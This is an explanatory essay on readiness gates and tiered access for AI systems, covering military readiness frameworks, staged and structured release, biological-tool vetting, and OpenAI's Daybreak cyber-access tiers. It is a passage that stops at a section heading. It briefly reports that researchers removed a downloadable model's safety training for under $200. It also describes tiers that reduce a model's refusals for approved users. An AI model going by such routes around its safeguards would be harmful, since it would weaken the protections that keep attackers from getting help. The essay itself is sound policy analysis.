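# Gating high-stakes AI deployment on operator and user readiness

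## What does it mean to gate an AI system on human readiness?

A readiness gate is a rule that withholds an AI system, one of its features or a wider release of it until someone has supplied specified evidence about the people involved. Other fields have similar rules. Pilots must certify on a new aircraft system before they fly with it, and *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) cites this precedent in proposing the same for AI in the armed forces. Laboratories that print DNA to order screen the orders in case a customer wants the material for a weapon, and *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares AI companies to these laboratories. A gate that tests for skill, as pilot certification does, gives no assurance that a user's purpose is harmless, which is what DNA customers have to show.

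Either requirement is harder to set for a general-purpose model. The same language model can write a poem, debug a program or summarise a patient's history, and the company that trains it cannot know in advance who will use it or for what purpose.

Whoever writes the rule has to decide what to withhold, from whom, and on what evidence, as well as who makes the decision and what would later restore or revoke access. The rule can cover a single feature. According to Shevlane, Google limits who may use a face-recognition feature of its cloud image service that works only on a set of celebrities. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, note that developers classify their own systems quickly but nobody verifies their work, while regulators have authority but move slowly and use coarse categories. They would prefer that an independent evaluation body certify the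 classification. Whether access can be revoked depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts the model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it and close their accounts. Once a customer has downloaded the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, the company can no longer monitor that copy or cut off access to it.

### A hospital and its triage notes

For example, a hospital might want its emergency nurses to draft triage notes with a general-purpose model that wasn't built for this job. These notes briefly record an arriving patient's complaint, condition and urgency. The nurse would type in her findings, the model would write the note, and she would correct and sign it.

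The developer is the company that trained the model and decides how to release it. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own service. An operator is a person who runs or supervises the system, such as the nurse at the desk or the senior nurse who oversees the shift. A user is anyone who gives the system requests or acts on its output, including the nurse at the desk and the doctor who reads the note and decides whom to see next. The doctor may never have used the model and may not even know that it wrote the note, so a gate that covers only people with a login will leave the doctor out.

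Laws and companies use these words differently. In the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, the developer is a "provider". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as any person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. When a patient at home types her symptoms into the same model, there is therefore no deployer, and no organisation whose procedures anyone could inspect. If a software firm builds a triage product on the model and sells it to the hospital, the Act calls that firm a "downstream provider".

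"Operator" is the most confusing term. In the EU AI Act, it covers providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors, which lets the law set common provisions for all of them, according to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025). Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses the word more narrowly in *Claude's Constitution*. There, operators are the companies and individuals that access Claude through its API, the interface through which other software sends requests to a model. They typically build products on Claude and often do not watch the conversations. In this sense, the hospital is the operator and the nurse is a user. OpenAI calls the same kind of customer a "developer". So when Anthropic writes that operators take on responsibility for appropriate use, it is referring to a business that accepts a usage policy, not a trained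 person using the system.

### Trust, competence and organisation

A trust check verifies who someone is, what they intend and what they have authority to do. In the hospital example, the developer might confirm that the account belongs to a real hospital and that the declared purpose is one the developer permits. The hospital would confirm that each login belongs to a registered nurse authorized to open those patients' records.

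Shevlane gives a medical example of such a check. A developer that does not want its language model used for diagnosis could vet applicants and refuse anyone who wants to use it that way, which is simpler than removing medicine from the training data. He calls this a procedural use control because it is part of the process for granting access, not part of the software. The vetting would exclude expert diagnosticians as well as laypeople, because it assesses applicants' purpose and not their skill.

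A competence test measures whether someone can do the task with the system, including when the system is wrong. The hospital would give the nurse a set of cases with drafts from the model, some of them mistaken, and see which ones she signs. It would be checking for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. For example, a nurse shows automation bias if she signs a draft that records normal breathing while the patient in front of her is gasping. The term does not apply if nothing in the notes or the room contradicts a wrong draft, because the model made the error and better judgment by the nurse would not have caught it.

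People also err by trusting a system too little. Browne and Bailey report that past military automation has produced both blind faith and outright rejection, depending on how designers presented the system and what feedback it gave. The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A single accuracy score can fail to show whether users do this. Suppose the model drafts 100 notes and gets 90 right. A nurse who signs everything finishes with 90 correct notes. A second nurse corrects all ten bad drafts but distrusts the model so much that she spoils ten good ones, so she also finishes with 90. To tell them apart, an evaluator needs to measure both the share of wrong drafts corrected (0% for the first nurse, 100% for the second) and the share of right drafts left alone (100% and about 89%). In triage the two kinds of mistake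 will rarely be equally harmful, so someone also has to decide how to weigh them.

Organisational readiness covers the procedures, staffing, authority and technical controls that a deployer needs. Browne and Bailey class much of this as governance, including a fallback or "kill switch", a channel for operators to report problems, version control, and monitoring after launch. At the hospital, an assessor would ask who may suspend the system at three in the morning, what the nurses do when it is down, and whether they have time during a shift to read a draft before signing it. Browne and Bailey warn that retraining may change a model, so a system that was ready at deployment can become unready later, even if the staff and manual stay the same.

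Passing one of these checks is weak evidence of passing the others. A nurse with a valid licence, a hospital login and no bad intentions passes the trust check but may still sign every draft without reading it. A colleague who catches every error fails the trust check on the day his contract ends, because he no longer has authority to open the records. A ward of authorised, skilled nurses fails the organisational readiness check if nobody on the night shift is allowed to switch the system off.

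### When the fault is in the model

A developer may also hold a model back because of flaws in the model itself. Microsoft researchers did something like this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose output they worried was often "unethical, biased or offensive". They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Shevlane observes that anyone determined enough could find a substitute online. He grants that such people may be more responsible on average, but calls withholding the code a very imprecise way to control use.

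A gate is on people if a licence, an exam result or a staffing plan would open it, and on the model if the developer would release the model after retraining it. Browne and Bailey separate the two in a checklist of five criteria for military systems: alignment (whether the system does what its commanders intend), justified confidence (whether tests support trusting it), governance, data readiness and human readiness. They would treat a poor result on alignment as a reason to stop until someone has fixed it, even if the crew is well trained. Their list has no criterion for whether the operators can be trusted, presumably because armed forces vet their people by other means. They acknowledge that the criteria overlap somewhat, since nobody can have justified confidence in a system that performs well alone but confuses the people working with it.

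Suppose a model that writes hospital notes invents a drug allergy in one note out of fifty. The developer could treat this as a defect and fix it before giving any hospital access, or it could release the model to hospitals whose nurses have shown that they catch invented allergies. In the second case, the competence test would replace a repair, and patients would be exposed to every error the nurses missed.

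### From readiness levels to tiered access

The vocabulary of readiness comes from engineering. NASA came up with the idea of technology readiness levels in 1969, and a 1989 paper defined them formally. On the scale that governments and industry now use, level 1 means that the basic principles have been observed, and level 9 means that the finished system has worked in real missions. *Understanding Human Readiness Levels*, by Salazar, See and colleagues, describes a long-standing complaint that the scale rates whether the components function but not whether people can use them. Johns Hopkins APL's *The Human Touch* gives the example of the Stinger anti-aircraft missile, which the US Army designed to hit 60% of the time. In soldiers' hands, the original design would have hit 30% of the time, partly because firing it took 18 steps. Such complaints led to a companion scale of nine human readiness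 levels, which, despite its name, rates how ready a technology is for its users, not how ready the users are.

AI companies began gating models because they feared misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but released only a much smaller version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use the full model for misleading news, impersonation, spam and abuse. In May the company described its approach as staged release, the gradual release of a family of models over time. It published the next size up and gave the two largest only to partners in AI and security who were working on society's preparedness for such models. According to OpenAI's fuller report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the intervals between releases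 allow time to weigh risks and benefits as the models grow. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version then available, might change its plan to publish the full model. It published that model in November.

OpenAI's evidence for releasing the full GPT-2 model was mixed. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, so the final release seemed to add little. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute had found that extremist groups could tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean that the staged release worked or that the original fear was too great. The available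 evidence doesn't show which. Other groups had released larger models by then anyway.

GPT-2's staged release was hardly a readiness gate in the strict sense. Only the partners had to supply evidence about themselves, and each stage opened to everyone. Shevlane classes the episode as selective disclosure, which he thinks is a blunt instrument because a smaller model is also worse at harmless uses, and because anyone who downloads a model can alter it or pass it on. His alternative, structured access, lets people use a model without handing it over to them, usually by keeping it on the developer's servers. It requires limits on who may use the model and for what, and safeguards to stop users from getting around those limits by modifying or copying the model. His early example is GPT-3, GPT-2's successor. OpenAI had to approve each applicant, and it sorted uses into those it considered generally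 safe, those it forbade and those it judged case by case. Shevlane accepts that this concentrates power in the developer, and suggests that governments or civil society bodies could set the standards for who gets which capabilities.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options along a gradient of six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an API, download, and fully open. Gating is a separate choice, which a developer can add to hosted, API or downloadable access. It is least reliable with downloads, because recipients can forward the files. Gates on hosted access can also fail. People share passwords and screens, and the weights of Stability AI's image generator, Stable Diffusion, leaked 12 days after the company began hosting it. Solaiman still considers gates worthwhile because they create some barrier to access.

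By 2026, conditions of access had largely replaced model size as the basis for gating AI systems. Toh and Jain report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have adopted frameworks in which a model's capabilities trigger stronger security and deployment controls, while Meta and Nvidia favour open weights. Some companies also run trusted access programmes, such as OpenAI's Daybreak, which give approved applicants a more capable or less restricted model. Toh and Jain object that the frameworks tell developers what to do as capability rises but largely don't specify who downstream may have access. They propose three tiers: open models for learning, models for research and development with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises, and frontier models for vetted organisations only, with logging and revocation. Access to the top tier would depend on legitimate need,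 organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse. A hospital could meet all these criteria without anyone testing whether its nurses notice a wrong triage note.

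## Who has proposed such gates, and on what grounds?

Military researchers, academics and think tanks have proposed readiness gates for AI, but they disagree about who has to be ready. Some would assess a weapon's crew or a school system's staff before they receive the AI. Others would sort users by identity and purpose. The broadest proposals concern whether society will have time to prepare its defences before a dangerous capability spreads.

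### Crews and institutions

Browne and Bailey propose making human readiness an explicit checkpoint for military AI. It would cover operators, commanders and support staff, and could extend to the developers who maintain the model. An assessor would ask whether these people know the system's limits and typical failures, whether they have procedures for using it, and whether someone is ready and authorised to shut it down. Browne and Bailey concede that the answers can be subjective. As firmer evidence, they suggest training completion rates, surveys of what operators know about the system's accuracy, results from field exercises, and certification in a simulator. Simulator certification is probably the most informative of these because it can show whether an operator overrides a bad recommendation, whereas a completion rate only shows that people finished the training.

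Commanders and procurement officials would use the assessment to decide on deployment. If the need was urgent, they could deploy a system that only partly met a criterion, as long as they knew of the shortfall and acted to reduce the risk. They would presumably use that exception most in wartime, when crews have the least time to train. The framework covers narrow AI built for a specific task, such as recognising targets or planning routes. It does not address general-purpose systems, such as one a hospital might adapt for triage notes.

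Legara, Jose and Martinez, who work at an AI research centre in the Philippine Department of Education, propose a gate for public services in *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026). The gate assesses whether an institution as a whole is ready to deploy a particular system at a particular scale. The system has to fit the institution's approval process and daily work. The institution also needs suitable data, qualified people who can review and override the output, money to maintain the system after the pilot, and a legal basis for the planned use.

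A team of technical staff, compliance experts, frontline workers and an outside reviewer would make this assessment before any pilot and revisit it before each expansion. The team could find the institution not ready, ready for internal validation, ready for a limited pilot, or ready for broader deployment. If no single official has the authority to deploy, the findings would go to a governance committee. Legara and colleagues give no overall score because some gaps are more serious than others. For example, the project may have to stop if nobody has settled whether schools may share pupils' data, but an institution that can train only a few operators may still be able to run a small pilot with tighter safeguards.

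The framework grew out of two projects in a large national school system. In one, a program estimated young pupils' body measurements from photographs to help staff decide which children to refer for further attention. The developers had an early model within two months, but negotiating approval and access at more schools took over six months longer. About a dozen schools have used the program. The other project analysed recordings of children reading aloud for signs that they might fall behind. Before any wider rollout, internal reviewers required limits on who could see a child's risk score, precautions against stigmatising labels, and a formal process for referring children to qualified staff.

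In both projects the model looked promising, but the institution was not ready for it. This is good evidence that unreadiness delays deployment, but weaker evidence that a gate prevents harm, since neither system went into wide use without the missing safeguards and there is no bad outcome to compare with. Legara and colleagues say that they have not validated the framework, and that independent teams need to try it in other sectors and countries before anyone recommends it for general use.

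"Readiness" can also refer mainly to the software. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) presents an index for deciding when to release AI agents, programs that can act on a user's behalf. Bousetouane is affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, which shares its name with the index. Each agent receives separate scores out of 100 for its behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and information, its compliance with rules, and its governance. The index combines these scores with a geometric mean, which penalises a single low score more than an ordinary average does. With equal weights, scores of 90, 90, 90 and 30 give 68, while the ordinary average is 75. Some faults, such as missing mandatory compliance evidence, block release regardless of the combined score.

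The governance score covers who owns and approves the agent, how they monitor it and how they handle incidents, so it includes part of what this field calls organisational readiness. But none of the four scores measures whether the person supervising the agent can tell when it is wrong, so an agent could score well even if its supervisor approves everything it does.

### Sorting users by identity and purpose

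Toh and Jain propose that national AI safety institutes or a standards body administer their three tiers of access. The assessor would first give each system a tier from 1 to 3 on each of four measures: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and a combined measure of its declared use and demonstrated safety (S). The system's final tier, T, is the highest of the four:

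T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A developer therefore cannot lower a system's tier by declaring a harmless purpose. If a tutoring program for schools can also work for long periods with authority to act outside the classroom, its autonomy pushes it towards tier 3.

A second formula limits how widely anyone may distribute the system. Breadth of access, X, runs from 0, where nobody has access, to 1, where anyone can download the system anonymously:

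X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

The limit B falls or stays the same as capability, autonomy or potential consequences increase, and better demonstrated safety can raise it. None of these variables measures the user's skill. The safety term describes the system, including whether it has passed tests for dangerous capabilities and whether its safeguards withstand tampering. Users of the higher tiers must identify themselves, and those of the top tier must also show a legitimate need and an organisation that takes responsibility, but nobody tests their competence. Two hospitals with the same purpose, legal status and security would receive the same access even if the nurses at one caught every invented drug allergy and the nurses at the other caught none.

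Tier 1 could still help prepare people. It is meant to teach students and the public how AI works, how to judge its output and where it fails, using deliberately limited models. But Toh and Jain do not require anyone to pass a test on this material before moving to tier 2.

Two proposals for biology also focus on who the user is. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, sorts tools such as protein structure models into four levels of risk. Anyone may download a tool at the lowest level, but at the other three users have to show that they are legitimate, with stricter criteria as the risk rises. The developer or hosting platform applies the criteria. If it keeps the tool on its own servers and lets users send requests, it can apply the criteria for a lower risk level, because it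 can monitor use and keep the safeguards in place. Carter and Butchello hope this will give more researchers access, including those whose circumstances make it hard to prove their credentials.

The framework draws on existing practice in biology and on interviews with experts, the first six of whom had set up or considered restrictions on access. GISAID, a database of influenza genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, on its servers, but only people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation may download the weights. These precedents show that scientists will tolerate some checks, but the checks might not stop a determined attacker, who could also have a university email address.

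*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) comes closer to a licence for individual users. It proposes a three-tier "know your customer" scheme for biological AI tools, inspired by anti-money-laundering rules that require banks to identify their clients. Developers currently rely on keyword filters, output screening and refusing certain content. Feldman and colleagues argue that these controls suit biology badly, because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do, and a novel threat may not resemble any known one. Developers have more reason to find out who their users are when they cannot recognise dangerous outputs.

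This is a strong reason to vet individuals, but it only supports checking whether they can be trusted. A driving licence also certifies skill, but skill can add to the risk when the worry is misuse. Competence makes a nurse safer with a triage model, but it makes a biologist who wants to build a weapon more dangerous.

### Preparing a whole society

Vetting users does little about a capability that will soon be cheap enough for anyone to obtain. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy writer Helen Toner argues that a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help a novice to engineer smallpox, usually becomes this cheap. The first model to reach that level may need one of the world's best computing clusters, but others can soon match it at a fraction of the cost. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium each year. Inspectors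 could start by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch everyone who owned land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that trying to deny access forever would be invasive and ineffective.

Toner proposes using the interval before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer". During this time, governments and companies would know what attackers will soon be able to do and could strengthen their defences. They might train the operators of power grids, screen orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. Developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases, and researchers by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Toner believed the buffer had already begun, when she wrote, for one such capability, helping novices to create known pathogens.

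Her proposed delay would give society time to prepare, but it is only loosely a readiness gate because nobody would certify that society was ready. The buffer would end when the capability became cheap, whether or not the grid operators had finished their training. She admits that very fast progress could make the buffer too short, especially if several new threats arrived at once.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already made an academic case for this kind of preparation in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as more developers appear, and that it obstructs good uses as well as bad ones. They define societal adaptation as reducing the expected negative impacts from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. For example, a hospital that practises working from paper records is adapting,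 because an AI-assisted attack on its computers would then do less damage, even if just as many attackers had the model.

Differential access would go further and give defenders a head start over attackers. Researchers writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, coined the term in 2025, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, promotes the idea for cybersecurity. The developer would rate each applicant organisation on its maturity (its security record and capacity to adopt AI tools) and its criticality (how much others depend on it). Organisations would generally need to be more mature to get access to more powerful hacking capabilities. The evidence might include past incidents, outside audits, security certificates and whether the organisation has staff who understand AI. This is closer to a competence test than anything in Toh and Jain's tiers,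 but it assesses organisations and their staffing, not how well individuals perform.

Differential access would also give priority and extra support to some organisations because they are unready. Many operators of critical infrastructure have few security experts, which attackers can exploit, and a gate based on maturity alone would admit these operators last. But the approach still sets baseline standards for security and compliance, which the neediest operators may have trouble meeting.

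AI companies make the decisions in the existing cyber access programmes. In their IAPS memo *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt call Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes important but limited in scope, and want the US government to take the lead. The Lawfare article criticises both companies for having no concrete strategy to turn access into better defences at the organisations that need them most. An overworked security team may get access to a model but have nobody free to fix the flaws it finds.

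The R Street Institute's *AI makes the cybersecurity game faster not new* argues that finding and patching software flaws is a better strategy than restricting the leading tools by tier, because those flaws give attackers their opportunities. This is a fair criticism of a scheme that only controls access. It is less persuasive against differential access as a whole, since giving defenders strong models early is one way to help them find flaws before attackers do.

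### The argument in premises

Most of these proposals rely on some version of the following argument:

1. How much harm an AI system does depends partly on the people who run it, supervise it or act on its output.
2. Someone can measure, before release, whether those people are ready.
3. People who are not ready can become ready while the gate is shut.
4. The gate keeps the system away from people who have not passed.
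5. The harm that the gate prevents outweighs the benefits lost by waiting.

Therefore, whoever controls the release of a potentially dangerous system should withhold it until the people involved have shown that they are ready.

The proposals give the most evidence for the claim that people affect the harm (premise 1). Browne and Bailey point to earlier military automation, which operators either trusted blindly or ignored. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers spent less than $200 on computing to remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, a model with downloadable weights. A user of such a model can therefore undo the developer's precautions. The biology proposals depend more on plausible scenarios. Carter and Butchello note that a tool for predicting how easily a new virus spreads could guide vaccine development or help someone design a worse virus.

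These proposals mostly assume that readiness is measurable (premise 2). Browne and Bailey list reasonable measures but give no data showing that crews who score well on them make fewer mistakes in the field. Legara and colleagues offer questions but set no pass mark. GISAID's email requirement establishes a user's affiliation but reveals little about intent. The problem is even harder for society as a whole, because Toner names defences worth building but doesn't say what level of preparation would make wider release acceptable.

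Whether a gate keeps people out (premise 4) depends on how the model is released and how much time has passed. Carter and Butchello, and Toh and Jain, argue convincingly that a developer cannot recall a model once its weights are public, so a lasting gate requires hosted access. Hosted access is not enough, though, because another developer may publish a comparable model. Toner's whole case depends on someone doing so, and the value of any gate would then depend on how quickly open-weight models catch up.

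None of the proposals includes a calculation of whether waiting is worthwhile (premise 5). The answer can change with small differences in the numbers. If a triage model used by untrained nurses causes two serious mistakes a month and prevents one, delaying it for three months to train them avoids a net three mistakes. If the model instead causes two a month and prevents four, the same delay leads to a net six more mistakes. Browne and Bailey accept slower deployment because the consequences of failure in combat could be so severe. The argument for speed is stronger in cybersecurity, since defenders without the new tools may face attackers who have them.

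### Can people become ready without using the system?

The main objection is to premise 3. People learn how a tool fails by using it, so if deployment has to wait until they are ready, it might never happen. OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment on similar grounds. It releases successive models into ordinary use so that people and institutions can adjust to each one before a more powerful one arrives. According to Lawfare, OpenAI also argues for distributing its cyber models more broadly, with graduated safeguards, while Anthropic has restricted its own to a small group.

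Browne and Bailey concede much of this. They write that people often can't become fully ready until the system is close to deployment, because they need the system itself or a high-fidelity simulator to train on. Waiting for every user to finish training could hold back a useful capability. As a compromise, they propose a minimum standard before first deployment, for example that key personnel have trained and initial procedures exist. Crews would continue to improve during early operational use. This makes the gate workable, but some people will use the system in those early operations before they are fully ready.

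The two school projects give the objection some support, since the teams ran into the delays over approvals and data when they tried to expand. Legara and colleagues reply that such obstacles can be seen before a system is scaled up if someone looks for them. That seems right for approvals and referral routes, which an assessor can check in documents. It seems less plausible for a teacher's reaction to a child's risk score, which she may not be able to predict until she has seen a few scores.

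A better reply is that people can use a system before its general release. They can practise on a simulator or run the system in shadow, alongside normal work with nobody acting on its output. In a small pilot, a few people can rely on it for real decisions under close supervision. The hospital could have its nurses practise on old cases with errors planted in the drafts, then run the model in shadow for a month, and then let one shift use it.

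Military testers have recommended similar methods for years. *Should you Rely on That AI?* reports on a January 2021 workshop held by the University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS). It calls for a "readiness mindset", in which testers evaluate the human and the machine as one system under mission conditions. They would use field exercises, wargames, simulation and data collected unobtrusively during use to check whether the tool is useful and usable, and whether operators rely on it appropriately. These recommendations came from workshop discussions, and the report does not compare crews who rehearsed this way with crews who did not.

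Each method also has a weakness. A simulator can only present situations that its designers thought to include, and the same report says that AI systems can face a nearly infinite number of them. This range is manageable for a program that recognises tanks but much harder to cover for a general-purpose model that one customer will use for triage notes and another for tax advice. People may also behave differently in a simulator. A nurse who knows she is taking a test, for example, has a reason to read every draft closely.

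In shadow use, the nurse writes her own note without seeing the model's draft. The hospital can compare the two to learn how often the model is wrong, but it can't learn whether she would have signed the bad drafts. If she sees the drafts, they can influence her notes, and the model is no longer running in the background.

Pilots come closest to real use, but they are small and unusually well supported. Legara and colleagues warn that a system may work in a pilot and then fail because nobody has budgeted to maintain it. Small samples also tend to miss rare errors. If a hospital checks 300 independent drafts and finds no dangerous mistake, it can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. A rate just under that limit would mean nearly 10,000 dangerous drafts a year in a health service that writes a million notes annually.

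The model may change after a successful rehearsal, so ARLIS wants testers to evaluate a system throughout its life. A crew that qualified on last year's version may need to qualify again.

All these methods require someone to choose and supervise the participants, which an air force or a hospital can do. The developer of a public chatbot can recruit volunteers, but it cannot rehearse with every future user, and volunteers who pass its vetting will rarely include the people most determined to misuse the model. Toner's proposal has the same difficulty on a larger scale. A government can practise its response to a cyberattack with a few hundred officials, but it cannot confine cheap hacking tools to one town for a pilot.

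## What do AI companies check before they grant stronger access?

AI companies already require some customers to qualify for stronger access, as OpenAI does for cybersecurity through Daybreak. Anyone can ask OpenAI's general-purpose models about computer security, but the models refuse many requests that could help an attacker. They refuse fewer requests from approved customers, and those in the higher of two tiers can also use models that OpenAI trained for security work and doesn't offer to the public.

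Attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from a programmer who wants to patch them or a thief who wants to exploit them. Since the wording of the request won't show which, OpenAI tries to find out who is asking, much as Feldman and colleagues propose for biology.

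### How an organisation gets in

Suppose the hospital's security team wants to search its patient-records software for flaws. Any employee can start an application for stronger access, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. OpenAI may ask about the hospital and its cybersecurity capabilities, the defensive work it plans, and the OpenAI account it expects to use.

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes the next steps. Persona, an identity-verification company, emails the contact named on the intake form to request a "Know Your Business" check, which verifies the hospital's identity as an organisation. OpenAI then checks whether the hospital is eligible and suitable, and tells it which tier it may use. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as reviewing code, analysing malware and confirming that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for more aggressive work, such as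 controlled attacks on the hospital's own systems to test their security.

Approval for Blue does not include Red. Every organisation approved for Red may use GPT-5.6 Cyber, one of the specialised models, but needs further approval to use its successor, GPT-6 Cyber. A large contract with OpenAI does not guarantee any of these approvals.

After the hospital is approved, the controls stay off until an owner of its workspace turns them on for chosen people or groups. If the team connects its own software to the model, an owner of the API account has to enable a specific project that serves only internal work. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each user also has to turn on a setting before making a request, or the usual refusals apply.

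The team then checks that the access works. OpenAI suggests asking the model to write a working exploit for a flaw made public in December 2025, and to test it only on a local machine. If the model complies, the hospital has probably configured its account correctly. OpenAI also lists the settings to check first if the model refuses.

Finally, the team starts its first real task, which OpenAI wants to be small, limited to something like one code repository or one type of security alert. Before the work begins, the hospital should name the person who will run it and the person who will review it. OpenAI also tells customers to keep people involved when a finding or a fix could have serious effects.

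Individuals apply through a different process and can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, prove their identity and secure their account with a physical security key. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions.

### A newer model can require a higher tier

The tier a customer needs depends on the model as well as the task. The table summarizes OpenAI's help pages as they stood after GPT-6 Cyber launched in November 2026. "Reduced" means that the model refuses fewer requests from an approved customer who has switched Daybreak on.

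| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Standard refusals | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard refusals | Standard, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Reduced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Standard | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
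| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval |

A hospital with Blue approval that moves from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol will therefore see the model start refusing requests again, even though its staff, purpose and security have not changed. This is probably because newer models are more capable, so approving the wrong customer could do more damage. Browne and Bailey also want assessors to look again when a model changes, but their reason is that a crew may not know the new version's faults. OpenAI's tiers address only the risk of approving the wrong customer, so a Red customer can move to GPT-6.2 Astra without showing that anyone on its team understands how the new model differs from the last version.

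At least for the riskiest work, moving from Blue to Red approval matters far more than moving from no approval to Blue. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6 Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test and ran it on its own models, but the gap is too large for a few badly chosen requests to explain.

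### What the requirements measure

Most of OpenAI's published requirements concern who customers are, what they plan to do and whether someone could steal their account, and few concern how well customers do their work.

| Kind of evidence | Organisations | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Business verification through Persona | Identity verification, minimum age of 18 |
| Purpose and authorisation | Planned defensive work, on systems they own or have permission to test, for internal use only | The same limits on systems and use |
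| Account security | Single sign-on for Red; a list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber | Advanced Account Security and a physical security key |
| Organisational readiness | An owner who gives access to chosen staff; a named runner and reviewer for the first workflow | None published |
| Competence | Possible questions about cybersecurity capabilities; no published test or pass mark | No published test or pass mark |

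The first two rows of the table, identity and purpose, are trust checks. The identity check is more reliable because a company's registration or a person's passport exists independently of the application. The purpose check relies more on what the customer says. OpenAI lists legal attestations among its access controls, and users have to agree to a policy that forbids breaking into systems without permission. These promises give OpenAI grounds to close an account, but they don't prove in advance that a customer owns the server it wants to attack.

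OpenAI partly makes up for this by monitoring how customers use its models after it grants access. If an organisation's traffic looks suspicious and passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw that organisation's access. Monitoring can catch a customer who lied on the form, but only after they have started using the model.

Someone who takes over an approved account gets its owner's permissions without applying for them. OpenAI therefore requires at least one of an individual's sign-in methods to be a certified physical key whose credentials can't be copied to another device. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager does not count. Anyone who turns this protection off can lose approval, has to verify their identity again, and may not regain access. These are the most exact requirements in the programme, and they exclude two specific models of key. They are also the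 easiest to verify, because the key supplies signed information about its model when the user registers it.

OpenAI publishes much looser requirements for organisational readiness. Naming a runner and a reviewer is a good idea because it makes somebody responsible for checking the model's work. But this step comes last, after OpenAI has granted access, and OpenAI doesn't say that it checks whether the reviewer is qualified or has time for the job. It asks for the names when a customer wants a faulty setup corrected. Much of the rest is advice. OpenAI recommends that customers run the models in isolated environments, keep them away from sensitive live systems and specify which actions they may take. It "strongly" encourages Codex users to adopt a mode that reviews risky actions before they happen, but doesn't require it.

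OpenAI's help pages and announcements don't mention a test, certificate or pass mark for competence. The closest thing is the question about an applicant's cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI also considers the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is presumably easier for a skilled team to demonstrate. Its staff may well turn down applicants who seem to lack the necessary skills, but outsiders can't know how often they do or what level of skill they expect.

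The exploit exercise at the end of onboarding tests the account rather than the user's competence. The result depends on whether the model carries out the request and whether somebody selected the right project, so a novice can pass and an expert can fail. To test the user, OpenAI would have to plant false findings among the model's results, much as the hospital could plant errors in its nurses' draft notes.

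Such a test would be useful because somebody has to judge these models' work. An analyst can waste time on harmless code by accepting a false finding, or leave the hospital exposed by dismissing a true one. A specialised model doesn't necessarily make her job easier. GPT-5.6 Cyber did worse than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol on one of OpenAI's internal evaluations, which scores models on finding flaws and reporting them well. OpenAI thinks this is because Cyber sometimes writes shorter, less detailed reports, which would also give a human reviewer less information to check.

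Organisations without skilled staff can also benefit by working through a security firm. Daybreak customers normally may not use the models on behalf of anyone else, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a partner programme that lets approved security firms do so. The partners include Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare. A partner agrees with its client what to test, reviews what the model finds and applies its own expertise before anyone acts. The client never gets direct access to the model. A small hospital with no security team could use the programme to hire qualified people instead of building its own team, which is a sensible answer to the difficulty of applying differential access to understaffed organisations. The programme still relies on OpenAI having chosen competent partners.

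### How the checks grew
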